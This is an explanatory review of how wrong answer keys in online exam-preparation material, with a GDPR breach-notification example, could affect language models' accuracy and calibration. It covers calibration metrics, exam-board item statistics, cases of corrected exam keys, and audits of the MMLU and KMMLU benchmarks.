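# How Confidently Wrong Exam-Preparation Material Affects Language Models' Calibration on Regulatory Questions

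## What the question is, and what calibration means

Publishers, tutors and candidates have put many practice questions for licensing and law exams online. Each question, or item, comes with a key, which is the option its author marks as correct, and often with an explanation. Some items are miskeyed, meaning that the key is wrong, and their explanations can sound as confident as any other. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. Wrong practice material in that text could make a model wrong about the rules, and could also damage its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right.

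The worry is greatest for regulatory questions, where a law, rule or official standard determines the answer for a given place and date. The following example is an invented question about a real law.

> Attackers have copied the bank details of a French company's customers. The breach is likely to result in a high risk to those customers. Under the EU's GDPR, when must the company tell them?
>
> A. Within 24 hours. B. Within 72 hours. C. Without undue delay. D. Within 30 days.
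>
> Key: B. Explanation: The GDPR gives a company 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach. When the risk is high, the company must therefore tell its customers within that time.

The GDPR, or General Data Protection Regulation, is the EU's main law on personal data. *Article 34 Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* requires the company to inform the people affected "without undue delay" and sets no limit in hours. The 72 hours come from Article 33. The law-firm guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* summarises that rule: a company that learns of a breach must notify the supervisory authority (the regulator) without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible. So the right answer is C.

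The mistake could do harm. Guidance posted on Issuu, apparently a copy of the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, advises companies to tell people without delay when, for example, identity theft is an immediate threat. In exceptional cases, it advises telling them even before notifying the authority. A compliance officer who had learned "72 hours" might instead wait three days to tell them.

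Article 33 is also under revision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. LexBlog (2025) reported that it would give companies 96 hours to notify the regulator and require notification only for breaches likely to result in a high risk. The June 2026 draft of the member states' negotiating text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps both changes. It does not amend Article 34, so the deadline for telling customers would stay as it is. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that talks would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own. None of this is law yet. In mid-November the German news site netzpolitik, on its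 topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the package as a proposal.

### Five ways to get one deadline wrong

The simplest fault is a wrong letter in the answer key. The author knows the rule and writes an explanation that gives the answer as "without undue delay", but then marks B instead of C. Or an editor shuffles the options and forgets to update the key. The key then contradicts the explanation, so a careful reader can catch the error without looking up the law.

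The invented item has a worse fault, because its key and explanation agree. Its author holds a misconception that others could easily share. Another page from the same law firm, *Communication to Data Subjects (Article 34 GDPR)*, correctly explains that telling customers has a higher threshold than telling the regulator, "but the same urgency applies". A hurried tutor could misread that as a 72-hour deadline for both. The Omnibus would make this mistake easier to make, since both duties would then start at the same threshold of high risk. When many authors make the same mistake, or copy it from one another, the same wrong answer appears in many texts, which is called a shared error. Slips tend to produce random errors, which vary from text to text. The difference between shared and random errors strongly affects what a model learns.

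An answer key can become wrong without anyone making a mistake, because the rule itself changes. Suppose the item had asked how soon the company must notify the regulator. "Within 72 hours" is the correct answer today. If the Omnibus passes in its present form, every copy with that key will be wrong from the day the change applies, and old copies may stay online for years. Conversely, an author who treated the proposal as settled may already have printed "96 hours", which is not the rule in force.

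An answer can also be wrong because it applies the law of the wrong jurisdiction. The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, and its Article 34 opens with the same words as the EU's. But the law firm Fieldfisher warns above its copy of the UK text (Fieldfisher's *Article 34 Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*) that it is still updating that text for a British act of 2025. Where the two laws differ, an item that mentions "the GDPR" without saying which one may have different right answers in the UK and the EU.

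Last, an item may have no single right answer. Suppose an item asks whether a clinic must tell its patients that a thief has stolen a laptop holding their files. Under Article 34 of the GDPR, the clinic doesn't have to tell them if encryption made the files unreadable to the thief, or if it has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to materialise. If contacting each patient would take disproportionate effort, the clinic can make a public announcement instead. The item therefore can't be answered reliably unless it says whether the files were encrypted. Even with all the facts, deciding whether a risk is "high" takes judgement, so an author who marks one option as correct is presenting a judgement as a fact. Article 70, in the consolidated text hosted by the Polish data protection authority UODO (2016), gives the European Data Protection Board the task of issuing guidelines on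 when a breach is likely to result in a high risk.

Regulatory questions are open to all five faults because legislatures set the answers. A notification deadline applies in one territory, from one date, and can change, whereas carbon's atomic number is the same in every country and every year. Legislatures also tend to write several similar deadlines. In its draft, the Council itself complains of "overlaps" among the EU's rules on reporting security incidents, and each overlap makes it possible to match a real deadline to the wrong duty.

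Most of these faults can be checked because the law is a public document with numbered articles and dated versions. By comparing the answer key with the law, a checker can find slips, misconceptions, superseded rules and rules from the wrong jurisdiction, provided they know which country and date the question refers to. A stray question on a web page may not give either. Judgement calls can't be settled this way, but the text of the law at least shows that the matter is open.

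### How a model learns from an item

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, given the tokens before it. This objective has no separate term for truth. If the invented item is in the text, training raises the probability of "72 hours" after a question of that kind, just as a correct item would raise the probability of "without undue delay". In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with the answers the model should give, and practice items already come in that form. Fine-tuning on instructions turns a predictor of text into an assistant, and developers often follow it with reinforcement learning from human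 feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that people prefer. "Post-training" covers everything after pretraining.

Label noise means wrong answers among the examples a model learns from. The term exactly fits fine-tuning on miskeyed exam questions but applies more loosely to pretraining, where the wrong answer is a few words in running text and nothing marks it as an answer to be learned.

### Calibration

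*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a predictor as calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate. Of all the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together and is separate from accuracy. A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though 30% of its answers are wrong and its confidence doesn't show which ones.

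The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts *N* answers into *M* groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the *m*-th group, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 20 answers at 90% confidence and 14 are right. Accuracy in the group is 70%, so the gap is 20 points and the model is overconfident.

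If these 20 answers belong to a test of 200 and the other 180 are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is only 2 points, even if all six errors concern breach notification. The formula also takes absolute values, so ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The calculation is only valid if the test's answer keys are correct. If the keys contain the same six mistakes as the model's answers, the evaluator counts all 20 as right, and the model appears ten points underconfident. A regulatory test that takes its answer keys from the practice material used in training could therefore hide the damage that material did to the model's calibration.

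ECE also has more general weaknesses. Its value depends on how the evaluator groups the answers, and a model can push it towards zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Many researchers therefore add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The 20 answers above score 0.25, and would have scored 0.21 if the model had given 70% confidence throughout. Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values.

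All these measures need a confidence for each answer, and there is more than one place to get it. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice item an evaluator can read off the probability of "B" directly. For a longer answer $y$ to a question $x$, the model's probability is the product over its $T$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}),$$

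so that each token's probability takes account of the question and of the tokens already written. The product shrinks as answers grow, so evaluators often take its *T*-th root. Alternatively, the evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". The two can disagree: as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model may have well-calibrated probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Someone asking a chatbot about a data breach sees only the words, including any hedging. Someone studying what training did to a model will usually want the probabilities as well.

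Even the probabilities depend on how the evaluator reads them. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) tested models on four multiple-choice benchmarks with and without prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the answer for the model before reading the probability of its next token. Prefilling consistently improved measured calibration without retraining. Two studies that read confidence differently may therefore report different calibration for the same model.

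A well-calibrated model may be unsure for two reasons. It may lack knowledge that it could get by reading Article 34, or the question may be ambiguous, like the item about the stolen laptop, in which case more reading won't help. ECE does not distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty. The distinction is useful for practice material because a confident answer key for an ambiguous question teaches a model to be certain when it should be unsure.

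Overconfidence has many possible causes besides bad data. Pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. The chat format seems to explain part of this, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer coming from the user. A chatbot that gives 72 hours as its answer with too much confidence is therefore weak evidence that the practice material in its training data caused the overconfidence. A convincing test would compare two models trained in the same way, except that only one was trained on the wrong material.

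### Three questions, and a missing experiment

The questions are whether wrong exam-preparation material makes models wrong about regulations, whether it makes them overconfident, and whether developers can find it before they train on it.

The first two questions can have different answers. A model trained on conflicting sources might give "72 hours" and "without undue delay" equal probability. It would then get more such questions wrong than a model trained on the statute alone, but its calibration would be perfect if it were right half the time. Conversely, training on confidently worded explanations might raise a model's confidence from 70% to 90% without changing its answers, 14 out of 20 of which were right.

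No published study appears to have added wrong exam material on law or regulation to a model's training and then measured the model's calibration on regulatory questions. The nearest work is only indirectly related. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) studies how a model's prior knowledge affects its calibration when developers fine-tune it, which is a related mechanism but not the effect of wrong exam material. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tests models' confidence on findings from the UN climate panel's reports and suggests data ablation (retraining with part of the data removed) as further work.

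*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) compares a one-billion-parameter model trained on a full pretraining mix with versions trained without code, mathematics, Reddit or instruction-style data. Every removal lowered the model's scores at grading distress in online posts. The version without Reddit relied heavily on the grade "Mild" and hardly used the others. The mix of training text can therefore shift a model's judgements before any fine-tuning. But the experiment uses "calibration" to mean how a model uses a severity scale, not how confident it is in an answer, and it removed whole sources regardless of whether their content was true.

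Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

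## What exam records show about flawed questions and wrong keys

Exam boards have to find wrong keys before they release results, and they usually start with the candidates' answers. If the strongest candidates tend to choose an option that the key marks as wrong, the board should check the key.

Boards look at two numbers for each item. Difficulty, written *p*, is the share of candidates who choose the key, so a high value means an easy item. Discrimination is how strongly getting the item right goes with doing well on the rest of the test. A common measure of it is the point-biserial correlation:

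$$r = \frac{M_p - M_q}{SD}\,\sqrt{pq}$$

Here $M_p$ is the average total score of the candidates who chose the key, $M_q$ is the average total score of everyone else, $SD$ is the standard deviation of all scores, and $q$ is $1-p$. The result lies between −1 and +1, and it is positive on a sound item because candidates who know the subject tend to pick the right option.

Take the invented GDPR item, whose key is "within 72 hours" although the right answer is "without undue delay". Suppose 100 candidates meet it in a longer test with a standard deviation of 10 points. Only 20 choose "72 hours", and they average 55 on the test. The other 80 average 70. So *p* is 0.20, and

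$$r = \frac{55 - 70}{10}\times\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = -1.5 \times 0.4 = -0.60.$$

An examiner can repeat the calculation for any other option, as if that option were the key. Suppose 65 of the 100 candidates chose "without undue delay" and averaged 71. The overall average is 67, so the other 35 candidates must have averaged about 59.6, and *r* for this option is about +0.55. An *r* of −0.60 for the key and +0.55 for another option is strong evidence that the item is miskeyed.

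But this only works if most good candidates know the rule. Suppose they had all revised from a guide that contains the 72-hour mistake. Now 70 candidates choose "72 hours" and average 70, while the other 30 average 60. The wrong key gets an *r* of +0.46 and looks like a good key. The calculation compares the key with what strong candidates believe, not with the law, so it is good at finding one author's slip but poor at finding an error that many candidates share.

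### Six years of corrections in Bangkok

*Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education* (Srisomsak, Sitticharoon and colleagues, 2025) covers 236 exams from 32 courses at the Faculty of Medicine Siriraj Hospital, a medical school in Bangkok, for the academic years 2017 to 2022. The school corrected 81 of the 14,238 items (0.6%). A quarter of the exams (59) contained at least one corrected item.

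Of the 81 items, 38 (46.9%) had more than one right option and 33 (40.7%) had a wrong key. The school gave every candidate the mark for another six (7.4%) and removed the last four (4.9%) from the exam. Wrong keys in the strict sense therefore made up about 0.2% of all items.

The school's software flagged any item with a *p* below 0.25 or a negative *r*. Staff also checked every item by hand for a key that was not the most popular option, or for several options with similar shares of the answers. They sent suspicious items to the course directors, and an item counted as corrected only if the director confirmed the fault.

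Both statistics were available for 77 of the corrected items. The two thresholds flagged 66 of these and missed 11, or 14.3%. Low *p* alone would have caught about 80% of the 77, and negative *r* alone about half.

Ten of the 11 misses were items with several right answers. There were 38 such items, and these ten (26.3%) passed both thresholds. Most of the items with a wrong key (72.7%) had both a low *p* and a negative *r*, as in the GDPR example.

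To see why, suppose 80 candidates who know the subject average 70 and split evenly between two right options, only one of which is the key. The other 20 average 55 and choose something else. Then *p* is 0.40. The 60 candidates who did not choose the key average 65, because 40 of them are strong candidates who picked the other right answer. That gives an *r* of +0.24, and neither threshold flags the item. The Siriraj data are consistent with this, since the additional right answers were more popular than the keyed ones and had about the same *r*. A better warning sign for such items is another option chosen by as many candidates as the key.

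The 14.3% figure probably understates how much the statistics miss. Course directors checked only the items that staff sent them, and staff picked those items from the pattern of candidates' answers. If most candidates shared the key's mistake, the item would have looked normal at both stages and would not be among the 81. So 0.6% is best read as a minimum. A flag doesn't prove that an item is faulty, since some items that needed no correction also had a negative *r*.

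These results are also difficult to apply to law because Srisomsak and colleagues traced all the faults to how people had written or keyed the items, and none to a change in medical practice. When a change in the law makes a key wrong, the item's old statistics still look good, because the candidates who produced them had correctly learned the old rule.

### Law exams

Items with two good answers are a familiar problem for law examiners. The *Central Examinations Board Chair's Report* from the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, describes how its examiners reviewed the civil and criminal litigation papers of December 2021. The examiners first read comments from the law schools without seeing any statistics, while a psychometrician, a specialist in test measurement, looked for items with odd results. An exam board then considered both reviews.

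The board credited a second answer on five of the 165 items. One of them asked for the best argument for excluding a confession from evidence. In the main group of candidates, 45% chose the intended answer, oppression, and 44% chose unreliability. Choosing unreliability also correlated more strongly with a high overall score. The examiners still thought oppression was the stronger argument, but they accepted that unreliability would also succeed in practice.

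The board considered the law and the wording of questions as well as the statistics. On one civil litigation item, 44% of candidates chose option B, 42% chose the key, and discrimination was poor. The board kept the key because B would have given the client wrong advice. On another item, 58% chose the key and discrimination was acceptable, so there was no statistical sign of a problem. But one law school argued that a second option was also correct, and the board credited both options because it agreed that the question's wording made this a reasonable reading.

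In California, some questions with good statistics turned out to be legally doubtful. According to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), the State Bar, which licenses the state's lawyers, had commissioned new questions for the exam in a hurry. After the exam, a contractor's analysis flagged 40 of the 200 multiple-choice questions, 23 of which had low or negative discrimination. The analysis flagged 45% of the 29 questions that the contractor had drafted with AI, roughly three times the rate for the rest.

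Twelve days before the exam, a legal expert reread all 200 questions and identified six as potentially inaccurate in law. The State Bar had already printed the papers, so it could not correct the questions. The contractor's own selection of questions to leave out of the scoring included only two of the six. It dropped the other four after the State Bar told it about the expert's concerns. Two of the six had been among the best-performing questions in a trial exam the previous November.

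Expert review also had gaps. The auditor's figures imply that the same expert had earlier revised and approved four of the six questions. The State Bar had assigned one person to questions in seven subjects, while the national body whose questions it previously used has two independent experts for each subject.

The auditor calls the six questions only "potentially" inaccurate, so none of this proves that they were wrong. The best-documented case here of a court finding an official key wrong comes from India, where the Common Law Admission Test (CLAT) selects students for the national law universities. Question 56 of the 2025 undergraduate paper dealt with the fundamental duty to protect the environment. According to Careers360, an Indian education site, the official key gave this duty to the State alone, and the Supreme Court objected that it left out citizens. Article 51A(g) of the Indian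 constitution places the duty on every citizen.

Candidates exposed the error by filing petitions over the exam in several high courts, and the Supreme Court transferred the cases to Delhi. Bar and Bench, a legal news site, reports that the Delhi High Court found errors in four questions on 23 April 2025. Careers360's *SC Verdict Reshapes CLAT 2025* recounts that the court declined to interfere with Question 56. Candidates appealed, and the Supreme Court ruled on 7 May in *Siddhi Sandeep Ladda versus Consortium of National Law Universities and Another*, in a judgment written by Justice Gavai (2025). The court expressed surprise at the official answer. Verdictum, another legal news site, reports that it also criticised the consortium for framing questions casually and ordered it to revise the marks and publish a new list of successful candidates.

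The consortium's lawyer offered to withdraw a different faulty question from all four versions of the paper, so that every candidate would have the same maximum score. The Delhi High Court (2025) later quoted that passage when it dealt with similar challenges.

A high court considered Question 56 and let the key stand. The right way to check a key in practice material is to compare it with the text of the law, but this takes careful reading, and even judges can disagree about the result.

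### Badly written items are a different problem

Researchers who study exam quality often report that half or more of all items are "flawed". They usually mean that the item breaks a guideline for writing good questions, which can happen even when the key is correct. For example, the right answer may be noticeably longer than the others, or the question may ask which statement is *not* true.

Pais, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations psychometric quality?*, found at least one such flaw in 55.8% of 800 anatomy items from a Portuguese medical school. Rush, Rankin and White (2016), in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, found such flaws in 71.2% of 1,925 items from a veterinary school in Kansas. The 0.6% of items that Siriraj corrected is about a hundredth of either figure. This ratio is rough because the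 schools and methods differ, but anyone who took "flawed" to mean "wrong" would greatly overestimate how many false rules such items contain.

The effect of these flaws on candidates is less clear. Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, ran an experiment at the University of Adelaide. They wrote 100 pairs of items, ten for each of ten types of flaw. Both items in a pair tested the same content, but one had a deliberate flaw. In a mock exam, 106 medical students answered the flawed versions for five types and the clean versions for the other five, and another 157 students did the reverse. The team lost two pairs to copying errors.

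Before the exam, the researchers predicted how each flaw would change scores. Five flaws had a statistically significant effect:

| Flaw | Correct answers, clean version | Correct answers, flawed version | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main idea is in the options, not the question | 64.0% | 50.8% | Harder |
| Question is phrased negatively | 50.3% | 60.7% | Harder |
| A name attached to a disease or sign gives a clue | 63.0% | 71.3% | Easier |
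| Longest option is the right one | 61.9% | 66.2% | Easier |
| Some wrong options are implausible | 47.0% | 51.5% | Easier |

Negative phrasing made items easier, contrary to the prediction. Pham and colleagues count four correct predictions out of ten and conclude that the effects of flaws are unpredictable. That is slightly harsh, because they had also predicted that putting options out of order would make no difference, and they found none.

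They found no significant effect of any flaw on discrimination, but Rush and colleagues did. Rush and colleagues' discrimination index is the share of correct answers among the top 27% of students minus the share among the bottom 27%. In the Kansas exams, items with implausible wrong options had an average index of 0.09, against 0.20 for items without them. Students also answered 95% of the items with implausible options correctly, against 80.1% of the others.

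The two results may be compatible. The Adelaide experiment had only ten pairs per flaw, too few to measure discrimination precisely. It estimated that implausible options lowered discrimination by 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.05. The Kansas fall of 0.11 lies inside that interval, although the two studies used different measures. The Kansas study was large but observational, and teachers may find it hardest to invent plausible wrong options on easy topics. If so, the easy topics, rather than the flaw, would explain part of the Kansas fall.

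Pais and colleagues also found small effects. Flaws accounted for 2.8% of the variation in difficulty and 0.8% of the variation in discrimination, and the second figure was not statistically significant. The part of the body an item covered accounted for more, 6.2% and 3.2% respectively. However, the raters agreed only modestly on which items were flawed, which tends to make a real effect look smaller.

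Rewriting weak items can still help. Ali and Ruit (2015), in *The Impact of item flaws, testing at low cognitive level*, rewrote 21 such items at an American medical school, and the average *r* rose from 0.05 to 0.19 when the next year's students answered them. The average for 23 unchanged items rose only from 0.05 to 0.06. Ali and Ruit also changed 14 of the 21 items to test the use of knowledge instead of recall, so the study can't show that removing flaws alone caused the improvement.

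Rush and colleagues advise teachers to review any item with a discrimination index below 0.10, in case it is flawed or miskeyed. But their own items with implausible options averaged 0.09, so teachers who followed this advice would review many easy items with correct keys. A clearly negative index is a better reason to suspect the key.

### Whether people learn the wrong answers

Candidates may also learn false answers from an exam or a practice test. Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The positive and negative consequences of multiple-choice testing*, gave people a multiple-choice test and later a general knowledge test on which they had to produce the answers themselves. The first test helped them recall correct facts. But the more wrong options they had read, the less it helped and the more often they gave one of those options as an answer, even though the researchers had warned them not to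 guess.

In *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, Fazio and colleagues tested people immediately and a week after they had studied. Both the benefit and the harm of multiple-choice testing were weaker after a week, but they remained. In a review, Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) conclude that the false answers seem to persist because people reason their way to them, not because the wrong options have become familiar. They also judge that the benefits of testing outweigh this harm.

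Telling people the right answers after a multiple-choice test reduces the harm from its wrong options. Butler and Roediger (2008), in *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects*, compared immediate feedback, delayed feedback and no feedback. With either kind of feedback, people later recalled more correct answers and gave fewer of the wrong options than without it.

In these experiments, nobody had endorsed the wrong options. A miskeyed practice item could be worse, because its key and explanation serve as feedback that confirms the wrong answer. A candidate who correctly chose "without undue delay" on the invented GDPR item would see that answer marked wrong. None of the four studies tested such false feedback, so its effect on candidates is an inference.

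If the inference is right, it also weakens the statistical check. Diligent candidates use the most practice material and tend to score well. If many of them learn a wrong answer from a popular guide and an exam key contains the same mistake, they will choose the keyed answer, and *r* will be positive.

### The need for many candidates

Both *p* and *r* require many people's answers to the same item, and *r* also requires each person's score on a common test. With few candidates, chance can strongly affect both values. Suppose an item's true correlation is +0.20, which is respectable for a classroom exam. By a standard approximation, *r* would be negative in about 2% of samples of 100 candidates, but in about 30% of samples of ten. A negative *r* would make the item look miskeyed even though nothing was wrong with it.

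The English bar exams had more than 800 candidates per subject, and California's had about 4,200. A practice item on a web page usually comes with a key and perhaps an explanation, but no record of who answered what. The company behind a large online question bank may hold such records, but copying the page into a training set doesn't copy them. *p* and *r* therefore can't be calculated for most online practice items, unless language models' answers can be used in place of candidates' answers.

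## How much practice material is wrong, and how it reaches training data

Without candidates' answers, anyone who wants to know how many keys in online practice material are wrong usually has to read and check the questions, which is slow. The reviewers for *Construction and Writing Flaws of the Multiple-Choice Questions*, published in 2022, spent 40 to 45 minutes per item checking only the writing.

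### Books and shared question banks

The 2022 study compared four kinds of practice material in obstetrics and gynaecology. The reviewers drew 2,300 items at random from the 11,195 in 20 resources and scored each one against 20 writing rules. The share of items that broke none of the rules was 38% in self-assessment books, 16% in question books that accompany textbooks, 10% in review books and 7% in question banks that individuals or websites share online.

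The reviewers deliberately left content off their checklist, so these figures don't measure how many answers were wrong. The ranking is also uncertain, partly because only three of the 20 resources were online banks. The most common flaw, at about 60%, was putting the options out of order, which made no difference to students' scores in the Adelaide experiment. The online banks did about as well as the review books on structural flaws but fell behind on flaws that make a question needlessly hard. Only 11% of their items were free of these, against 54% in self-assessment books. Unsorted options must belong to this second group, because the other kinds of flaw affected too few items to include such a common one. They may therefore explain much of the online banks' poor result.

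The study also lists earlier reviews in subjects closer to regulation. In business law, 33% of 440 test-bank items were flawless, as were 25% of 400 in auditing. Two accounting reviews found 94% and 33% of items flawless. That gap probably reflects differences in the checklists more than in the books, since the earlier checklists ranged from nine rules to 31. Material from teachers isn't much better. *Evaluation of MCQs from MOOCs for common item writing flaws* (Costello, Holland and Kirwan, 2018) found a flaw in about half of 204 quiz questions from free online courses. The veterinary exams that Rush and colleagues reviewed had only a slightly larger share of flawless items than the published obstetrics questions, which averaged 23%.

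Authors who write carelessly may also check their answers carelessly, which would make online banks a likely place to find wrong answer keys. The obstetrics study did not test this link.

### An audit of exam questions from the web

The best evidence on the accuracy of answers comes from an audit of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test released in 2020 that was a standard for language models for several years. Students collected its questions from free online sources, including practice exams, textbook websites and flashcards. The test set has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects.

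In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) created MMLU-Redux by having 14 experts re-examine 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. For each question, an expert decided in order whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key matched it. The experts also searched for each question online and compared the source's answer with MMLU's. If they could not find the question, they looked for evidence in textbooks or on government websites.

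The team estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions were faulty, after weighting each subject by its size. The kinds of fault differed greatly between subjects:

| Fault | All of MMLU (estimate) | Professional law | Professional accounting | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| No right option | 0.62% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
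| Several right options | 1.54% | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | 2% | 0% | 33% |
| Any fault | 6.49% | 18% | 6% | 57% |

Virology accounts for about 1% of MMLU's questions but, on these estimates, more than a quarter of its wrong answer keys. Most of the virology questions came from a textbook's website. Many of the wrong keys belong to simple questions, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when MMLU's makers copied the material. In copying some chemistry questions, the makers also cut five options to four and dropped the right one.

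Other mistakes were already in the source. In a logic question from a publisher's website, one formula is marked correct and another is marked wrong, though they differ only by a redundant pair of brackets. A flashcard set on the study site Quizlet lists a "solid slope" fallacy, a term the experts found almost nowhere else online.

Where the mistake arose matters a great deal for training, because a model trained on the textbook's website would have been exposed to the right virology answer instead of the strange term in the flashcards. In many cases the experts could not tell what had gone wrong, so the 1.42% can't be divided into copying errors and errors in the original material. The rate of wrong keys on the original web pages may therefore be lower.

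### Law and accounting

Of the 100 professional-law questions, 18 were faulty. Eleven had several right options, and only two had a wrong answer key. With a sample this small, the true rate of wrong keys could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. It is much clearer that professional law has a disproportionate share of questions with several right options. The subject makes up 11% of MMLU but nearly four-fifths of the estimated number of such questions.

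Gema and colleagues explain that legal principles are open to interpretation, so legal questions often have no definitive answer. If MMLU is typical, law questions from the web are more likely to present one of several defensible answers as the only one than to give a false answer. A model that learned from them might be overconfident more often than wrong.

The accounting questions came mainly from the financial accounting section of the exam for US certified public accountants (CPAs), and the experts rated them highly. Five of them had no correct option. In one, the answer key was $242,000, but the correct calculation gave $241,843. Gema and colleagues blame the copying for this loss of precision.

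Almost none of the law or accounting questions name a country, although they assume US law and accounting practice. The experts evidently did not count this as a fault, because they marked no accounting question as unclear. If they had, most of the accounting sample would have failed. An American candidate knows which country's rules the exam covers, but the same question on a web page may give a language model no indication of the country. Gema and colleagues also warn that answers may become outdated when standards change, but they had no separate category for outdated answers.

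The figures for law have two other weaknesses. The team measured agreement between experts in five subjects, but law was not one of them. An expert who looked up a question online could also have found the same mistake on another site. The experts were instructed to rely on credible sources and their own judgement, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Did the models memorise wrong keys?

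In most subjects with many faulty questions, the models' answers matched MMLU's key less often on those questions than on sound ones, as expected. In professional law and formal logic, they matched it about as often, or more often. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised these questions in pretraining, since otherwise they should not have been able to give the faulty key's answers.

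That claim, if right, would be direct evidence that models learn wrong keys from the web, but "faulty" covers much more than "wrongly keyed". In 11 of the 18 faulty law questions, more than one option was right, and the key may well have been one of them. In another five, the question or the options were unclear, but the key may still have been the most sensible choice. A model that knew the law could have matched the key on all 16 without having seen any of them before. Likewise, a candidate who chose "oppression" on the English bar exam's confession question could have done so without memorising the key. In formal logic, nine of the 13 faulty questions had several right options and only one had a wrong key.

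Eighteen questions are also too few for this comparison. If a model agrees with the answer key on 70% of sound law questions and behaves the same way on faulty ones, its agreement on 18 faulty questions could still fall anywhere between about 50% and 90% by chance.

Virology offers a better test because 33 of its 100 sampled questions had wrong keys. The team listed scores for ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without the faulty questions. In virology, all ten scored between 55% and 60% on the full set and between 86% and 93% on the sound questions, so they had mostly disagreed with the faulty keys. In law, removing the faulty questions lowered five scores, raised three and left two unchanged. These comparisons are rough because some of the published scores are inconsistent. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's 76% on the 75 sound chemistry questions would be 57 right answers,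 but its 53% on all 100, which include those 75, would be only 53.

The virology result is evidence against these models having memorised MMLU's keys wholesale. It is weaker evidence on whether they learn mistakes from practice material, because the original textbook website probably had the right answers. A better test would use only law questions with a wrong key. At the rate in the sample, MMLU should contain about 30 of them. If models repeatedly chose the answers marked correct in those keys, memorisation would be a much more plausible explanation, though they could have learned the answers from copies of MMLU or from the practice pages behind it.

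### Korean licence exams

KMMLU, a Korean counterpart to MMLU, includes about 35,000 questions taken from websites where people upload past exams. In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to look for faults in these questions and simple text matching to find those that gave away their own answers. These methods flagged 7.66% of the questions. The most common problems were unclear or ungrammatical wording (3.67%), faulty notation (2.42%) and missing information, such as a table the question refers to (1.46%).

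About 0.1% of the questions revealed their own answers. One, about drainage channel design, includes a note from the website saying that the question is being restored after an error, asking readers to supply the missing options, and giving the correct answer as number 3.

None of these categories covers wrong answer keys, and GPT-4o was not told to check the answers. So 7.66% is the rate of badly presented questions, and the rate of wrong keys in KMMLU could be higher or lower. Hong and colleagues also found that 5.36% of the test questions were duplicates, and duplication can copy one wrong key into several questions.

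The team then built two cleaner sets. One, KMMLU-Redux, contains 2,587 questions from 100 technical qualification exams. The researchers checked the questions by hand, removed duplicates and any that matched text in a large web corpus, and dropped those that at least four of seven small models had answered correctly. To avoid outdated knowledge, they used only the most recent exam for each qualification, but for six qualifications, including construction equipment maintenance, that exam dated from 2005. Where safety rules have changed since then, the answer keys for those exams could now be wrong.

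Hong and colleagues built KMMLU-Pro from official papers for 14 professional licences, which they downloaded from government sites instead of exam-sharing websites. They used GPT-4o to extract the text and had 23 people check the result. They wanted to avoid errors in online copies and to use questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training. They also wanted to test Korean professional knowledge, which translations of American questions don't cover. The set has 2,822 questions from the latest exams, and the team planned to replace them every year.

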